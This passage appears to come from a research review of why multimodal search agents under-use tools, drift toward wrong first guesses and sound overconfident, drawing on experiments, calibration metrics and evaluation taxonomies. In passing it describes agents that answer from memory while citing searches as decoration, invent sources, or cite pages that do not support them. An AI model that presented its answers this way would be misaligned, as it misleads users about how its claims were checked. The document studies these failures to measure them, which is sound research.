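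The prompt's wording could still make the problem worse, but there is little evidence on how much. *VTC-Bench* (2026) tested three multimodal models with no tools, a weak tool prompt and a strong one, and performance rose as the prompts became fuller. This doesn't show that the models called tools more often, because a fuller prompt may have helped them use the tools better. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's study, the prompt told most models to search only for current or obscure facts, but a coding error meant that GPT-5 mini never received this instruction. It searched about as often as Grok 4 Fast, which did receive it, but the two are different products with different search tools, so the comparison is weak evidence of the instruction's effect.

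One could easily test the effect of "if needed" by giving Qwen3-Omni the same 360 tasks, replacing that phrase with an instruction to search before answering, and counting the calls. Li and colleagues didn't report such a test, so we don't know how much of the 0.2 is due to the phrase.

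## Why do an agent's searches follow its wrong first guess?

An agent that uses its search engine still has to choose a query. OmniAtlas searched for its wrong guess, the LaSalle Street Bridge, so the search couldn't test that guess.

### What a search for the guess can show

As the OmniAtlas run showed, a search that names the guess should leave the agent's belief in it roughly unchanged. Some illustrative numbers (not measurements) show how much more a better query could change that belief.

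Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.8 to the Chicago bridge and 0.2 to a local bridge in Joliet. It searches for the Chicago bridge by name. Such a search returns matching pages with probability 0.95 if the man saw the Chicago bridge, and also with probability 0.95 if he saw the local one. By Bayes' rule,

P(Chicago | match) = (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.8

The 0.95 cancels, so the agent's belief should stay at 0.8, even after ten more searches of the same kind.

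Now suppose the agent searches for movable bridges near Joliet instead. This search turns up a suitable bridge with probability 0.9 if the man saw a local bridge and 0.1 if he didn't. If it succeeds,

P(Chicago | success) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

A single search made the agent's favored answer the less likely one. If the search had found nothing, the same calculation would have raised the belief in Chicago to about 0.97. The search is a real test because its result could have raised or lowered that belief.

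The agent goes wrong when it treats pages that match its guess as evidence that the guess is right. If it acts as though a wrong guess would turn up matching pages only 30% of the time, its confidence in the guess rises from 0.8 to 0.93 after one search and 0.98 after two, although it has learned nothing about the video. *Explore Before Committing* (2026), which proposes a new search method for research agents, warns that when the first direction is wrong, more tool calls may only make the agent more confident in it.

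A query can name the guess and still test it, as long as the result could conflict with the guess. Looking up where the LaSalle Street Bridge is would have done this, but the agent looked up its construction date, and a search for any bridge's construction date can return one whether or not the guess is right.

Most agents work through a single sequence of steps, which makes it easy to get stuck on one guess. *Explore Before Committing* points out that such an agent has to pursue one candidate first, even when several are plausible. The model then writes each new query with that guess in its context.

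The pages that an agent opens are therefore a skewed sample of the evidence. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) treats them as such and tries to estimate, from the few documents an agent opened, what the whole set of candidates supports. On a public research agent, averaging over the opened documents gave a poor estimate. A method that accounted for how the agent selected documents, and used predictions for the full set, cut the error by 60.1%.

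### An older meaning of "query drift"

Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, used the term "query drift" long before AI agents existed. *Pseudo relevance feedback* (2008), a textbook page, describes a common way that queries drift. The software runs the user's query, assumes that the top few results are relevant, and uses them to expand the query for a second search. This mostly works. But if someone asks about copper mines and the top results all concern mines in Chile, the new query may shift towards documents about Chile. Some work in the 1990s also used the term for a slow change in the user's interests.

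In both the copper mines and Chicago bridge examples, an unchecked assumption shapes the next query. In the copper example, the user's query was fine, but its results led to a bad second query. With tool-query drift, the first query can already be wrong, and later ones can keep the same mistake. OmniAtlas's searches all stayed on Chicago, so they had drifted from the video rather than from an earlier query.

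### Suggesting a wrong answer

The bridge run shows drift once, in one model. To measure how much a wrong guess changes an agent's searches, researchers need to run the same agent on the same question with and without the guess. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, made this comparison with ten text-only agents.

A program generated small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 documents, most of them only a sentence or two long. One question asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents based on firsthand records from the time name the right author, three later records name a wrong one, and the rest are irrelevant. Because the program made everything up, the models couldn't answer from memory.

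Each agent had a keyword search tool, which returned up to three documents with short snippets, and a reader that opened one document in full. It could make up to eight calls in total. In one version of the task, the agent received only the question. In the other, the user also named the wrong author as their tentative answer and asked the agent to check it. The question, documents and tools were the same in both versions, and each model worked through 200 such worlds.

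The suggestion lowered accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, the fast model in its family, and by 42.0 points for the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol. Four other models lost between 15.2 and 34.0 points. Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed no detectable loss. Xiao and Yu excluded the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because it returned too many empty responses, and returned them more often without the suggestion than with it.

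When the user suggested the right author, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 30.5 points. Gemini-3-Pro's success on the bridge question fits the same pattern. Luna again changed the most, gaining 30.5 points from a right suggestion and losing 43.5 from a wrong one. On these questions, a user's suggestions would have to be right about 59% of the time to help Luna on balance.

### Where the counter-evidence gets lost

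Final scores don't show whether the suggestion changed the agent's searches or only its conclusions. So Xiao and Yu tracked the counter-evidence, meaning the documents that support the right author. An agent can fail to retrieve these documents, retrieve them but not open them, or open them and still give the wrong answer.

The arrows in this table go from the version without a suggestion to the version with a wrong suggestion. The last column counts incorrect answers that contained the wrong author's name, only for runs in which the agent opened counter-evidence.

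| Model | Loss of accuracy (points) | Retrieved counter-evidence (%) | Opened it (%) | Wrong author after opening it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0 → 20.5 | 75.5 → 20.5 | 19 → 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5 → 34.5 | 75.5 → 33.0 | 1 → 0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5 → 66.0 | 58.0 → 25.5 | 2 → 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5 → 75.0 | 74.5 → 67.5 | 23 → 45 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 75.5 → 73.7 | 1 → 25 |
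| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3 → 75.4 | 75.3 → 74.4 | 5 → 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | 75.5 → 75.5 | 73.5 → 75.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None detected | 79.5 → 80.5 | 76.5 → 78.0 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | None detected | 77.0 → 79.0 | 76.5 → 77.0 | 0 → 0 |

Luna and Sol mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence because many of their queries contained the wrong author's name. The share of such queries rose from 14% without a suggestion to 79% with one for Luna, and from 15% to 68% for Sol. A results page had room for only three documents, and three documents named the wrong author, so a query with that name could easily return nothing else. This is the clearest measurement so far of tool-query drift, and it closely matches the Bayesian example, in which the agent also searches for its guess and gets back documents about it.

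Both models generally used the counter-evidence when they found it. Sol opened it in 66 runs that included the wrong suggestion, and none of those runs ended with the wrong author. Those may have been easier cases, but they suggest that Sol's problem was finding the evidence rather than understanding it.

Qwen3-Next still retrieved counter-evidence in about two-thirds of its runs, but it often didn't open the document. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax opened it nearly as often as before (MiniMax slightly less), but gave the wrong author more often. A better query would have changed little for these three models, because they usually already had the right document. So a wrong guess can do a lot of damage without any tool-query drift.

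Opus 5's results show that drift is a matter of degree. The wrong author's name appeared in 29% of its queries after the suggestion, up from 16%, but its accuracy didn't fall. An agent can apparently search for its guess some of the time without losing accuracy, as long as its other searches could turn up a different answer.

Xiao and Yu caution that their search tool matches words, so a query that includes a name will favor documents with that name. Luna may have copied the name from the user's message without favoring that author, and the results would have looked the same. The harm in their setup is the same in both cases. But a search engine that matches on meaning, or returns more than three results, might have turned up both authors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the web.

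The bigger problem is that a user supplied the guess. A model might follow it out of deference, or because a user's belief is often reasonable evidence, rather than from a tendency to confirm what it already thinks. Xiao and Yu also ran a version in which each model stated its own initial hypothesis before searching. Accuracy then changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's 9.5-point improvement was detectable.

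That result should make us less confident that models are generally trapped by their own guesses. But the experiment isn't a close match for the bridge question. No model has reason to think a particular person wrote an invented book, so any guess it made would have been weak. OmniAtlas, by contrast, had a famous film connecting its guess to the question. A much better test would use questions about real subjects, chosen because the model's prior is strong and wrong.

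### How search results and earlier work can set the direction

An agent can also pick up a wrong hypothesis during the search. Xiao and Yu tested this with questions such as who directed a fictional symposium in 2003. Three documents supported the right person and two supported a wrong one. The first results page always contained one document for each person and one irrelevant document. The two versions of this page differed only in whether the document supporting the right person or the wrong person came first.

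Putting the wrong document first made nine of the ten models choose the wrong person more often. The increase ranged from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66.0 points for MiniMax. For Fable 5, missing responses left the direction of the effect uncertain. When the models instead received all five relevant documents in full and didn't have to search, the order had no detectable effect on any model except Qwen3-Next, where the effect was 7.5 points.

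When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened a document supporting the right person in only 58 of 200 runs. It never chose the wrong person in those runs, but it did in about 40% of the other 142. It seems to have often accepted what it found first. The same model had resisted the user's wrong suggestion, so resisting one source of bad guesses doesn't protect an agent from another.

Part of the effect is less serious than it sounds because the agents had only three tool calls. An agent that searched once and opened two documents could end up with one document for each person, and often no good reason to prefer either. Agents that received every document could see that three favored one person and two the other. In the published example, the wrong name comes from the symposium's bulletin and the right one from a document titled as recollections, so a careful reader might well choose the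 bulletin. Many models declined to choose, including GLM-5 in 89% of its runs. When an agent has equal support for both people, the order of results may do little more than break the tie.

In the remaining experiment, Xiao and Yu tested the effect of earlier work. They gave agents questions that required following four documents in sequence, such as finding the organization founded by the curator of a fictional event. Before an agent started, they filled its history with ten searches along a route that led nowhere. Because a long history could be distracting whatever it contained, they compared this with a history of almost the same length made up of ten irrelevant searches. They counted an agent as having switched if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

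Eight of the nine models tested switched less often after the dead-end history than after the irrelevant one, and MiniMax showed no difference. The drop was largest for Qwen3-Next, which switched in every run with no history, in 87% of runs with the irrelevant history, and in only 23.5% with the dead end. For the other seven models, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points.

An agent may keep searching for its wrong first guess because the model continues the pattern in the text in front of it. For an agent stuck on the Chicago bridge, each query about Chicago would make another a little more likely. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the agent persists because it has invested in its plan, as people sometimes do. Xiao and Yu found no sign of that in the agents. Describing the same earlier searches as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant made no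 detectable difference.

In another test, the agents ran their own searches, with the first five results pages set up to favor the dead end. Most agents that searched past those pages found the productive route, though Haiku did so just under half the time. But an agent can finish on the wrong track simply because it stops too soon, and many runs ended before the agent reached an ordinary results page. Qwen3-Next reached one in only 12.5% of its runs, compared with 99.5% for Opus 5.

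### When the guess is the model's own

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied guesses that the models made themselves. They adapted an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. After each proposal, he told them whether it fitted the rule. The rule was any three increasing numbers.

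Someone who guesses that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12. That set fits the rule, but it would also fit if the guess were wrong. Trying 1, 2, 3 is more useful because it fits the rule too, which it wouldn't if the guess were right. The six people who got the rule right on their first announcement had tried 1.79 sets that broke their current guess for every one that obeyed it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

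In the version for language models, a model states its current guess, proposes three numbers and learns whether they fit, for up to 45 rounds. The starting numbers satisfy four different rules, so the first guess is often wrong. One starting set is −9, 55, −71, which could be an example of "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" or "at least one multiple of 3". The main measure is the same as Wason's:

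I:C = (tests that break the current guess) / (tests that obey it)

Jhaveri and colleagues ran 80 games on each of eleven configurations, which included three models both with and without extended reasoning. With the basic instructions, every configuration proposed more numbers that obeyed its guess than numbers that broke it. The ratio of breaking to obeying tests ranged from 0.14 (about one to seven) for Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning to 0.72 for Qwen3-14B without it. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning to 73% for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

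Configurations with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often. Instructions that encouraged models to test opposites also raised success in most cases, which suggests that the link is at least partly causal. But the ratio leaves much of the variation in success unexplained. For example, extended reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33 to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The models are older than most of those Xiao and Yu tested, and some current models may behave differently.

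A test that fits the guess can still refute it. Suppose a model guesses "three odd numbers" when the real rule is "three odd numbers with the largest in the middle". If it tries 3, 5, 7, it will learn that these numbers break the rule, so its guess is too broad. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which psychologists raised against Wason's interpretation in the 1980s, and reply that the hidden rules in their game are generally broad.

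The objection matters more for web search than for the game, where every test produces a yes or no about the hidden rule. In the game, a model that tests only its own guess will still sometimes get a no. A search engine returns results without checking the guess behind the query, so an agent searching for the construction date of the wrong bridge can keep getting good results. A preference for confirming tests that slows a model down in the number game could therefore keep a search agent wrong indefinitely.

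### When the guess starts with a picture or a sound

None of these experiments involved images or audio. An omni-modal agent has to identify something in the media before it can search for it, so misidentifying it is another way to start from a wrong guess.

Take the earlier example, in which the mention of the film leads the agent to give the Chicago bridge a probability of 0.8. Suppose a clear view of the bridge shows details that are 20 times as likely if it is the local one. The agent's belief in Chicago should fall to about 0.17. If the view is blurred and the details are only 1.2 times as likely, the belief falls only to 0.77. The agent goes into its first search with nearly the same belief that it would have had without looking. If it also mishears an unclear word as "LaSalle", and treats that as three times as likely under the Chicago hypothesis, the belief rises to about 0.91. (These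 numbers are again only illustrative.)

Poor perception can therefore give the agent false evidence, or so little good evidence that it relies on its prior instead. Either could have happened in the OmniAtlas run, since the agent may have misheard the speaker.

The error becomes harder to notice when the agent uses a text search engine, because it has to put what it saw into words and may write a name instead of a description. For example, it may search for "LaSalle Street Bridge", which is a conclusion, instead of "movable bridge near the Joliet Iron Works", which describes what the video shows and leaves the bridge's identity open. The engine never receives the video, so its results can't reveal a mismatch between the name and the bridge in the video. *VideoSearcher* (2026), which trains agents for this kind of task, includes a test of whether they can turn clues from a video into effective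 queries.

*Struct-Searcher* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem using a question about when a building was built. If an unclear picture could show either the Eiffel Tower or the Tokyo Tower, an agent that immediately picks one will base all its later reasoning and searches on that choice. The paper's system instead keeps both towers as hypotheses and looks for evidence on each. The example illustrates the argument but doesn't measure how often agents make this mistake.

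*Watching, Reasoning and Searching* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this, with a benchmark of 500 questions that require both a video and the web. In one example, the agent has to recognize a museum from the video and then find the catalogue number of a particular exhibit. The agents could not go back to the video once they started searching.

Liu and colleagues compared two arrangements. In the first, the model wrote notes on the relevant visual cues, then searched using the notes and the question. In the second, a single agent watched the video and searched in one continuous run, without separate notes. They expected the single agent to be more vulnerable to what they call goal drift. As it reads more web pages, it may lose track of what it saw, and irrelevant material from the web can then push its searches further off course. In the first arrangement, the model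 can still consult its notes as it searches.

Their scores offer only weak support for this. On the hardest 217 questions, four of the six models did worse as single agents, but only by 1.4 to 2.3 points, or three to five questions each. The other two did slightly better. Over all 500 questions, four of the six did better as single agents, with Gemini-3.1-Pro rising from 51.8% to 53.6%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the researchers didn't count how often a query had lost a cue from the video.

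Goal drift also differs somewhat from tool-query drift. An agent with goal drift may have seen the right thing and later lost track of it. By contrast, OmniAtlas correctly placed the speaker at the Joliet Iron Works in its first sentence and still had that sentence in its context when it wrote a query about Chicago, so a better memory would not have helped.

Notes can't correct a misreading either. Liu and colleagues trace many of the wrong answers to cues the model misread on its first viewing, and they connect these misreadings with what they call categorical errors. GPT-5.4 made 103 such errors when it worked from notes and 99 as a single agent, while Gemini-3.1-Pro made 79 and 86, respectively. If their interpretation is right, the notes mostly preserved the original mistakes. For example, an agent that had written the wrong name, "LaSalle Street Bridge", in its notes would have had that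 name available for every search.

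## Why do the wrong answers sound so sure?

A language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so a reader can learn little from its tone about whether the answer is correct. Researchers usually measure a model's confidence by asking it to rate that confidence as a number along with its answer.

### Calibration and confidence on wrong answers

An agent is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

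ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracy(i) − confidence(i)|

Here nᵢ is the number of answers in bin i and N is the total. A score of 0 means perfect calibration, but a perfectly calibrated agent's confidence can still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is right 40% of the time and always reports 40% confidence.

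A narrower measure is the mean confidence on wrong answers. If W is the set of questions the agent got wrong and pᵢ is its confidence on question i, then

mean confidence on wrong answers = (1 / |W|) × Σ pᵢ, summed over W

An agent that gives three wrong answers with confidence 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 scores 2.55 / 3 = 0.85. The score measures how sure the agent sounds when it is wrong. It does not measure calibration, because it leaves out right answers.

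### Search raised confidence and code lowered it

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested three versions of a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B. The first answered from memory, the second had a tool and instructions for using it, and the third had also been trained with reinforcement learning to use the tool well. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. To keep the comparison fair, they measured confidence only on questions that all three versions got wrong.

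The arrows in this table go from the direct version to the prompted version to the trained one.

| Questions | Tool | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5 → 34.3 → 43.1 | 0.879 → 0.901 → 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7 → 22.4 → 27.4 | 0.859 → 0.911 → 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2 → 4.4 → 18.2 | 0.968 → 0.915 → 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7 → 5.8 → 19.8 | 0.968 → 0.904 → 0.879 |
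| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4 → 48.6 → 77.0 | 0.971 → 0.913 → 0.890 |

The trained search agent was right far more often than the direct version, but it was also more confident in its remaining wrong answers. The code agents' confidence in wrong answers fell from 97% to 87%, partly because it had started so high, but they were still badly overconfident.

On Natural Questions, about two-thirds of the rise in confidence came with the training rather than with the tool and its instructions. But training doesn't always raise confidence, since the trained code agents were the least confident of their group. The search questions were all factual, the code questions were all mathematical, and the two training methods differed, so the subject or the training may partly explain the contrast, along with the tool.

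### Why might the tools differ?

Xuan and colleagues' explanation is that a mistake in code often produces an error, so the agent can detect the problem, while a search engine nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The agent may then treat having searched as proof that it has checked, especially if the pages share words with its query.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments tested only the effect. One could test the explanation by checking whether confidence changes when error messages are hidden from the code agent, or when the search engine reports that no page addresses the question.

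If they are right, that would explain why both failures produce confident answers. An agent that under-calls gets no result that could contradict it, so it keeps its fluent first answer. The direct version of Qwen2.5-3B had 88% confidence in its wrong answers to Natural Questions without looking anything up.

An agent that drifts gets plenty of results, and none of them signals a mistake. The search returns real pages and the program runs without an error. OmniAtlas's 94 years, with sources and a calculation behind it, therefore looked better checked than Qwen3-Omni's 51. (An agent can also answer from memory and add sources afterwards as decoration.)

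Xuan and colleagues didn't sort the wrong answers by failure, so their results don't show that drift makes an agent surer than under-calling does.

### Can search improve calibration?

Search can make an agent more confident in its wrong answers and still improve its overall calibration, because the agent gets fewer answers wrong. This probably happened in the pilot study. On Natural Questions, the direct version was right 15.5% of the time. If it was about 88% sure of all its answers, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 72 points, compared with a measured calibration error of 53 points for the trained search agent.

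A better search engine helps in the same way. On SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, the trained 3B agent answered 34.8% correctly when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and its calibration error was 61 points. With live web search, it answered 76.2% correctly. Even if it had claimed complete certainty every time, its confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by only about 24 points.

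*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) found a similar benefit in ten much larger models. The models forecast the outcomes of 150 prediction-market questions at five dates, with and without search. Their forecasts were graded with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the event doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.90 for a forecast of 0.95 and 0.49 for a forecast of 0.7.

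Search improved the overall Brier score of all ten models, though it worsened the score in 6 of the 50 model-date combinations. The Brier score combines accuracy and calibration, so the improvement may only reflect better information. But any added overconfidence was too small to cancel the overall benefit.

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) report the most dramatic result in favour of search. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, hid the confidence label the scientists had attached to each, and asked models to recover it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 48.7% of the time without search and 89.3% with it. This is weak evidence of how well an agent judges its own answers, because the task was to recover the scientists' confidence. The reports are also public, so a search could have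 found the original sentence with its label.

### Larger and multimodal agents

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four commercial models on 783 factual questions, with and without search. With search, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.7%, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.10 to 0.17. The other three models showed the same pattern, which Kale attributes to overconfidence.

These figures are weak evidence that search makes large models too sure. An agent that is right 90.7% of the time can be overconfident by at most 9.3 points on average, so overconfidence alone can't explain an error of 17 points. The results also conflict on how many questions GPT-5 got wrong after searching, with one table listing 131 and another implying about 73.

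*Video-Browser* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, and it tests multimodal agents, which had to find and watch online videos to answer 450 questions. It compares a basic search agent with an improved system that writes better queries and previews videos before choosing which to study. With Gemini-3.1-Pro, the improved system raised accuracy from 39.8 to 45.1% but nearly doubled the calibration error, from 21.3 to 39.0 points. With the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy rose from 11.6 to 27.3% and the error fell from 69.7 to 56.8 points. Both systems could search, so these differences show the effect of a more thorough search process rather than of search itself.

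If an agent is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, Gemini's average confidence rose from about 61% to 84%, while its accuracy rose by only 5 points. Qwen's average confidence rose from about 81% to 84%, so its calibration improved almost entirely because it was right more often.

Liang and colleagues removed the images from the improved Qwen system, leaving it with transcripts and other text. Accuracy fell by nearly two-thirds, from 27.3% to 9.8%, but average confidence fell only from about 84% to 81%.

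*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar result in Qwen3-VL-8B without search tools. In roughly 64 to 73% of cases, varying parts of the model's trajectory barely changed its stated confidence in what it had seen. A model's confidence may therefore depend only loosely on the evidence and reasoning behind its answer.

Poor perception can also produce confident mistakes before an agent searches for anything. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested omni-modal models without tools on clean and corrupted inputs. In the four models it examined most closely, corrupting the text, visuals and audio together raised the share of wrong answers given with high confidence from 17.1% to 31.5%.

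### Training an agent to report its doubts

Ordinary training for search agents rewards a correct answer and ignores how sure the agent was. Xuan and colleagues added stated confidence, q, to the reward:

R = 1 + β₁ × [1 − (1 − q)²] if the answer is right

R = −β₂ × q² if the answer is wrong

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence matters. If both are 1, a right answer with 90% confidence earns 1.99, while a wrong answer costs 0.81 with 90% confidence and only 0.01 with 10%. With equal constants, the agent does best on average by reporting its true chance of being right. (Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives q = β₁p / [β₁p + β₂(1 − p)], where p is that chance, and this equals p when β₁ = β₂.)

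The formula also gives every right answer a reward of at least 1 and every wrong answer a reward of at most 0. Under an earlier reward, right and wrong answers both earned 0 when the agent reported zero confidence, so an agent could play safe by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. When Xuan and colleagues trained the 3B model with that reward, its calibration error on Natural Questions fell to 0.09, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

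With the new reward, accuracy on the same questions was 45.5% and calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.30. The largest reduction was 68%, from 0.61 to 0.19, on SimpleQA-verified. The agents also became better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, which they could not have done by simply lowering every score.

An error of 0.30 is still large, and for the code agent on AIME 2024 the error only fell from 0.69 to 0.57. Xuan and colleagues trained text-only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on short answers and mathematics, so the method may work differently in a large omni-modal agent. The reward also doesn't depend on the quality of the queries, so an agent trained this way could still search only for the LaSalle Street Bridge. At best, it would report less confidence in the result.

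It would help to know which part of a multimodal agent's answer is doubtful. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give separate confidence scores for what it saw, v, and how it reasoned, r, and combines them as 2vr / (v + r). A score of 0.3 for identifying a bridge and 0.95 for the subtraction would give 0.46, so high confidence in the arithmetic wouldn't hide a doubtful identification. But this works only if the visual score falls when the identification is doubtful. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* found that in the trained model the visual score was even less sensitive to changes in the trajectory, barely moving in 70 to 79% of cases.

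A confidence score given at the end also comes too late to improve the search. *DualStake* (2026) instead tracks confidence at each step of retrieval. It also notes that there is little work on calibrating research agents.

### Do sources make readers more trusting?

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a randomized experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants read AI-generated answers to nine search queries, on topics such as gun control and vaccines, and rated how much they trusted them. Reference links raised trust on average, and invalid links, whether broken or invented, raised it as much as valid ones. The effect was clear for only three of the nine topics.

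Highlighting the AI's low-confidence passages lowered trust, and highlighting both low- and high-confidence passages lowered it by less. A company that wants users to trust its agent therefore has some reason to show sources without showing uncertainty.

Other evidence is more mixed. In *Search Arena* (2025), where users chose between answers from different models, irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with a preference for an answer as supporting ones were. But human judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) preferred answers with fewer citations and marked down those whose citations didn't match the reference list. In an experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants overrelied on wrong answers less when sources were listed, although they opened any of them only 22 to 28% of the time. The researchers had chosen accurate, high-quality sources,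 which an agent on the open web may not find.

Readers judge answers better when they can easily see how those answers were produced. In experiments on data analysis, *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found that wrong claims seemed less accurate to readers when citations opened the steps behind them.

Opening an ordinary link is less likely to expose drift, because the page may be genuine and the agent may report its contents accurately. The reader would have to go back to the video to notice a mistake like the LaSalle Street Bridge error.

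## How can an evaluator tell the two failures apart, and how common are they?

An evaluator who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the agent skipped a search or searched for the wrong thing. Even a long answer gives little evidence of which happened. In *Mr.LHDR*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave systems 102 research questions that depend partly on images and measured what share of the necessary intermediate conclusions each system stated. GPT-5.5 stated 73.6% with web search, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 73.2% without a search tool.

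The evaluator therefore has to read the trajectory. Several research groups have done this for hundreds of runs, but their error categories mostly mix under-calling and drift, so their counts show only roughly how common each failure is.

### One label for both failures

OmniGAIA has the most directly relevant counts. For each failed run, a language model received the question, the correct answer, a worked solution and the trajectory, and chose one or more causes from a list of six. The cause "Ineffective Tool Call" applies if the agent failed to make necessary calls "or used tools but did not obtain the required information". It therefore covers under-calling and drift, but also sensible searches that happened to find nothing.

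Li and colleagues report a rate of 35.3% for Gemini-3-Pro and 81.1% for Qwen3-Omni. These must be shares of all 360 tasks, although they look like shares of the failed runs. For Gemini-3-Pro, 127 of 360 tasks gives 35.3%, but no whole number of its 135 failures does, since 47 gives 34.8% and 48 gives 35.6%.

Dividing by the number of failures changes the picture. The counts in this table are derived from the published percentages.

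| Model | Failed tasks | Failures with the label | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 135 | 127 | 94% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 312 | 292 | 94% |
| OmniAtlas (30B) | 285 | 214 | 75% |

The label's overall rate is much lower for Gemini-3-Pro than for Qwen3-Omni only because Gemini-3-Pro fails less often. The label fits 94% of the failures of each of these two very different models, so it is not much help in working out what went wrong.

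The judge was supposed to choose "Reasoning Error" when the agent "found all correct facts" but then made a logical mistake or an invalid assumption. It gave Qwen3-Omni that label on 287 tasks (79.7%), so at least 267 of the model's 312 failures carry both labels (292 + 287 − 312 = 267). An agent can hardly lack the required information and also have found all the correct facts, so the judge probably applied at least one label more loosely than its definition allows.

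For Qwen3-Omni, the number of tool calls gives a better estimate. Even if its average of 0.2 calls per task was rounded down from just under 0.25, at least 270 of its 360 runs contained no calls. It answered only 48 tasks correctly, so at least 222 of its 312 failures (71%) involved no call. Since the questions required tools, nearly all of these runs count as under-calling, though the model may also have misperceived something in many of them.

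This calculation works only because Qwen3-Omni made so few tool calls. For a model that calls its tools often, the average doesn't show whether the calls in a failed run could have found the answer.

### Looking for faults behind right answers

*Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* uses more specific labels. It tested four models on the same 200 questions, with up to ten tool calls per question, which produced 800 trajectories. The questions came from *MMSearch-Plus*, a benchmark by Tao, Teng and colleagues (2025) that asks about video frames and figures from research papers. One question shows a concert photo and asks when the singer performed.

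A language model judge checked each trajectory for six faults:

- **Modality shortcut:** the agent answers without making enough use of the image.
- **Phantom grounding:** it cites a page that doesn't support its claim.
- **Wrong evidence, right answer:** it reaches the right answer through a false fact or a faulty step.
- **Over-retrieval laundering:** it searches repeatedly, but takes its answer from memory.
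- **Cross-modal contradiction:** it accepts text from the web that conflicts with the image.
- **Provenance hallucination:** it invents a source that no tool returned.

Of the six labels, modality shortcut is the closest to under-calling, because it includes runs in which the agent made no image-related call. None is specific to drift. OmniAtlas's bridge answer would probably count as a cross-modal contradiction, since it placed a Chicago bridge in Joliet. But that label describes the result of the drift, and it would also fit an agent that wrote good queries and then relied on an inaccurate page.

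The researchers then calculated a stricter score that counts an answer only if it is right and the judge found no fault. Among runs that produced an answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 61.3% to 54.0% because the judge found a fault in 9 of its 76 right answers. The other three models lost between 0.6 and 3.0 points. The judge found no fault in most of the right answers. But the stricter score only reclassifies right answers, so it can't show how often under-calling or drift leads to a wrong one.

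Both scores also exclude the 232 runs that ended without a proper answer. In 194 of these, the agent had used up its ten calls. An agent that keeps searching for a wrong guess could easily end up in this group, so excluding these runs may hide some drift.

To check that the questions required the image, the researchers replaced it with a blank one and reran 208 cases that a model had answered correctly. Only two answers were still right, and in both cases the text of the question contained enough information to answer it.

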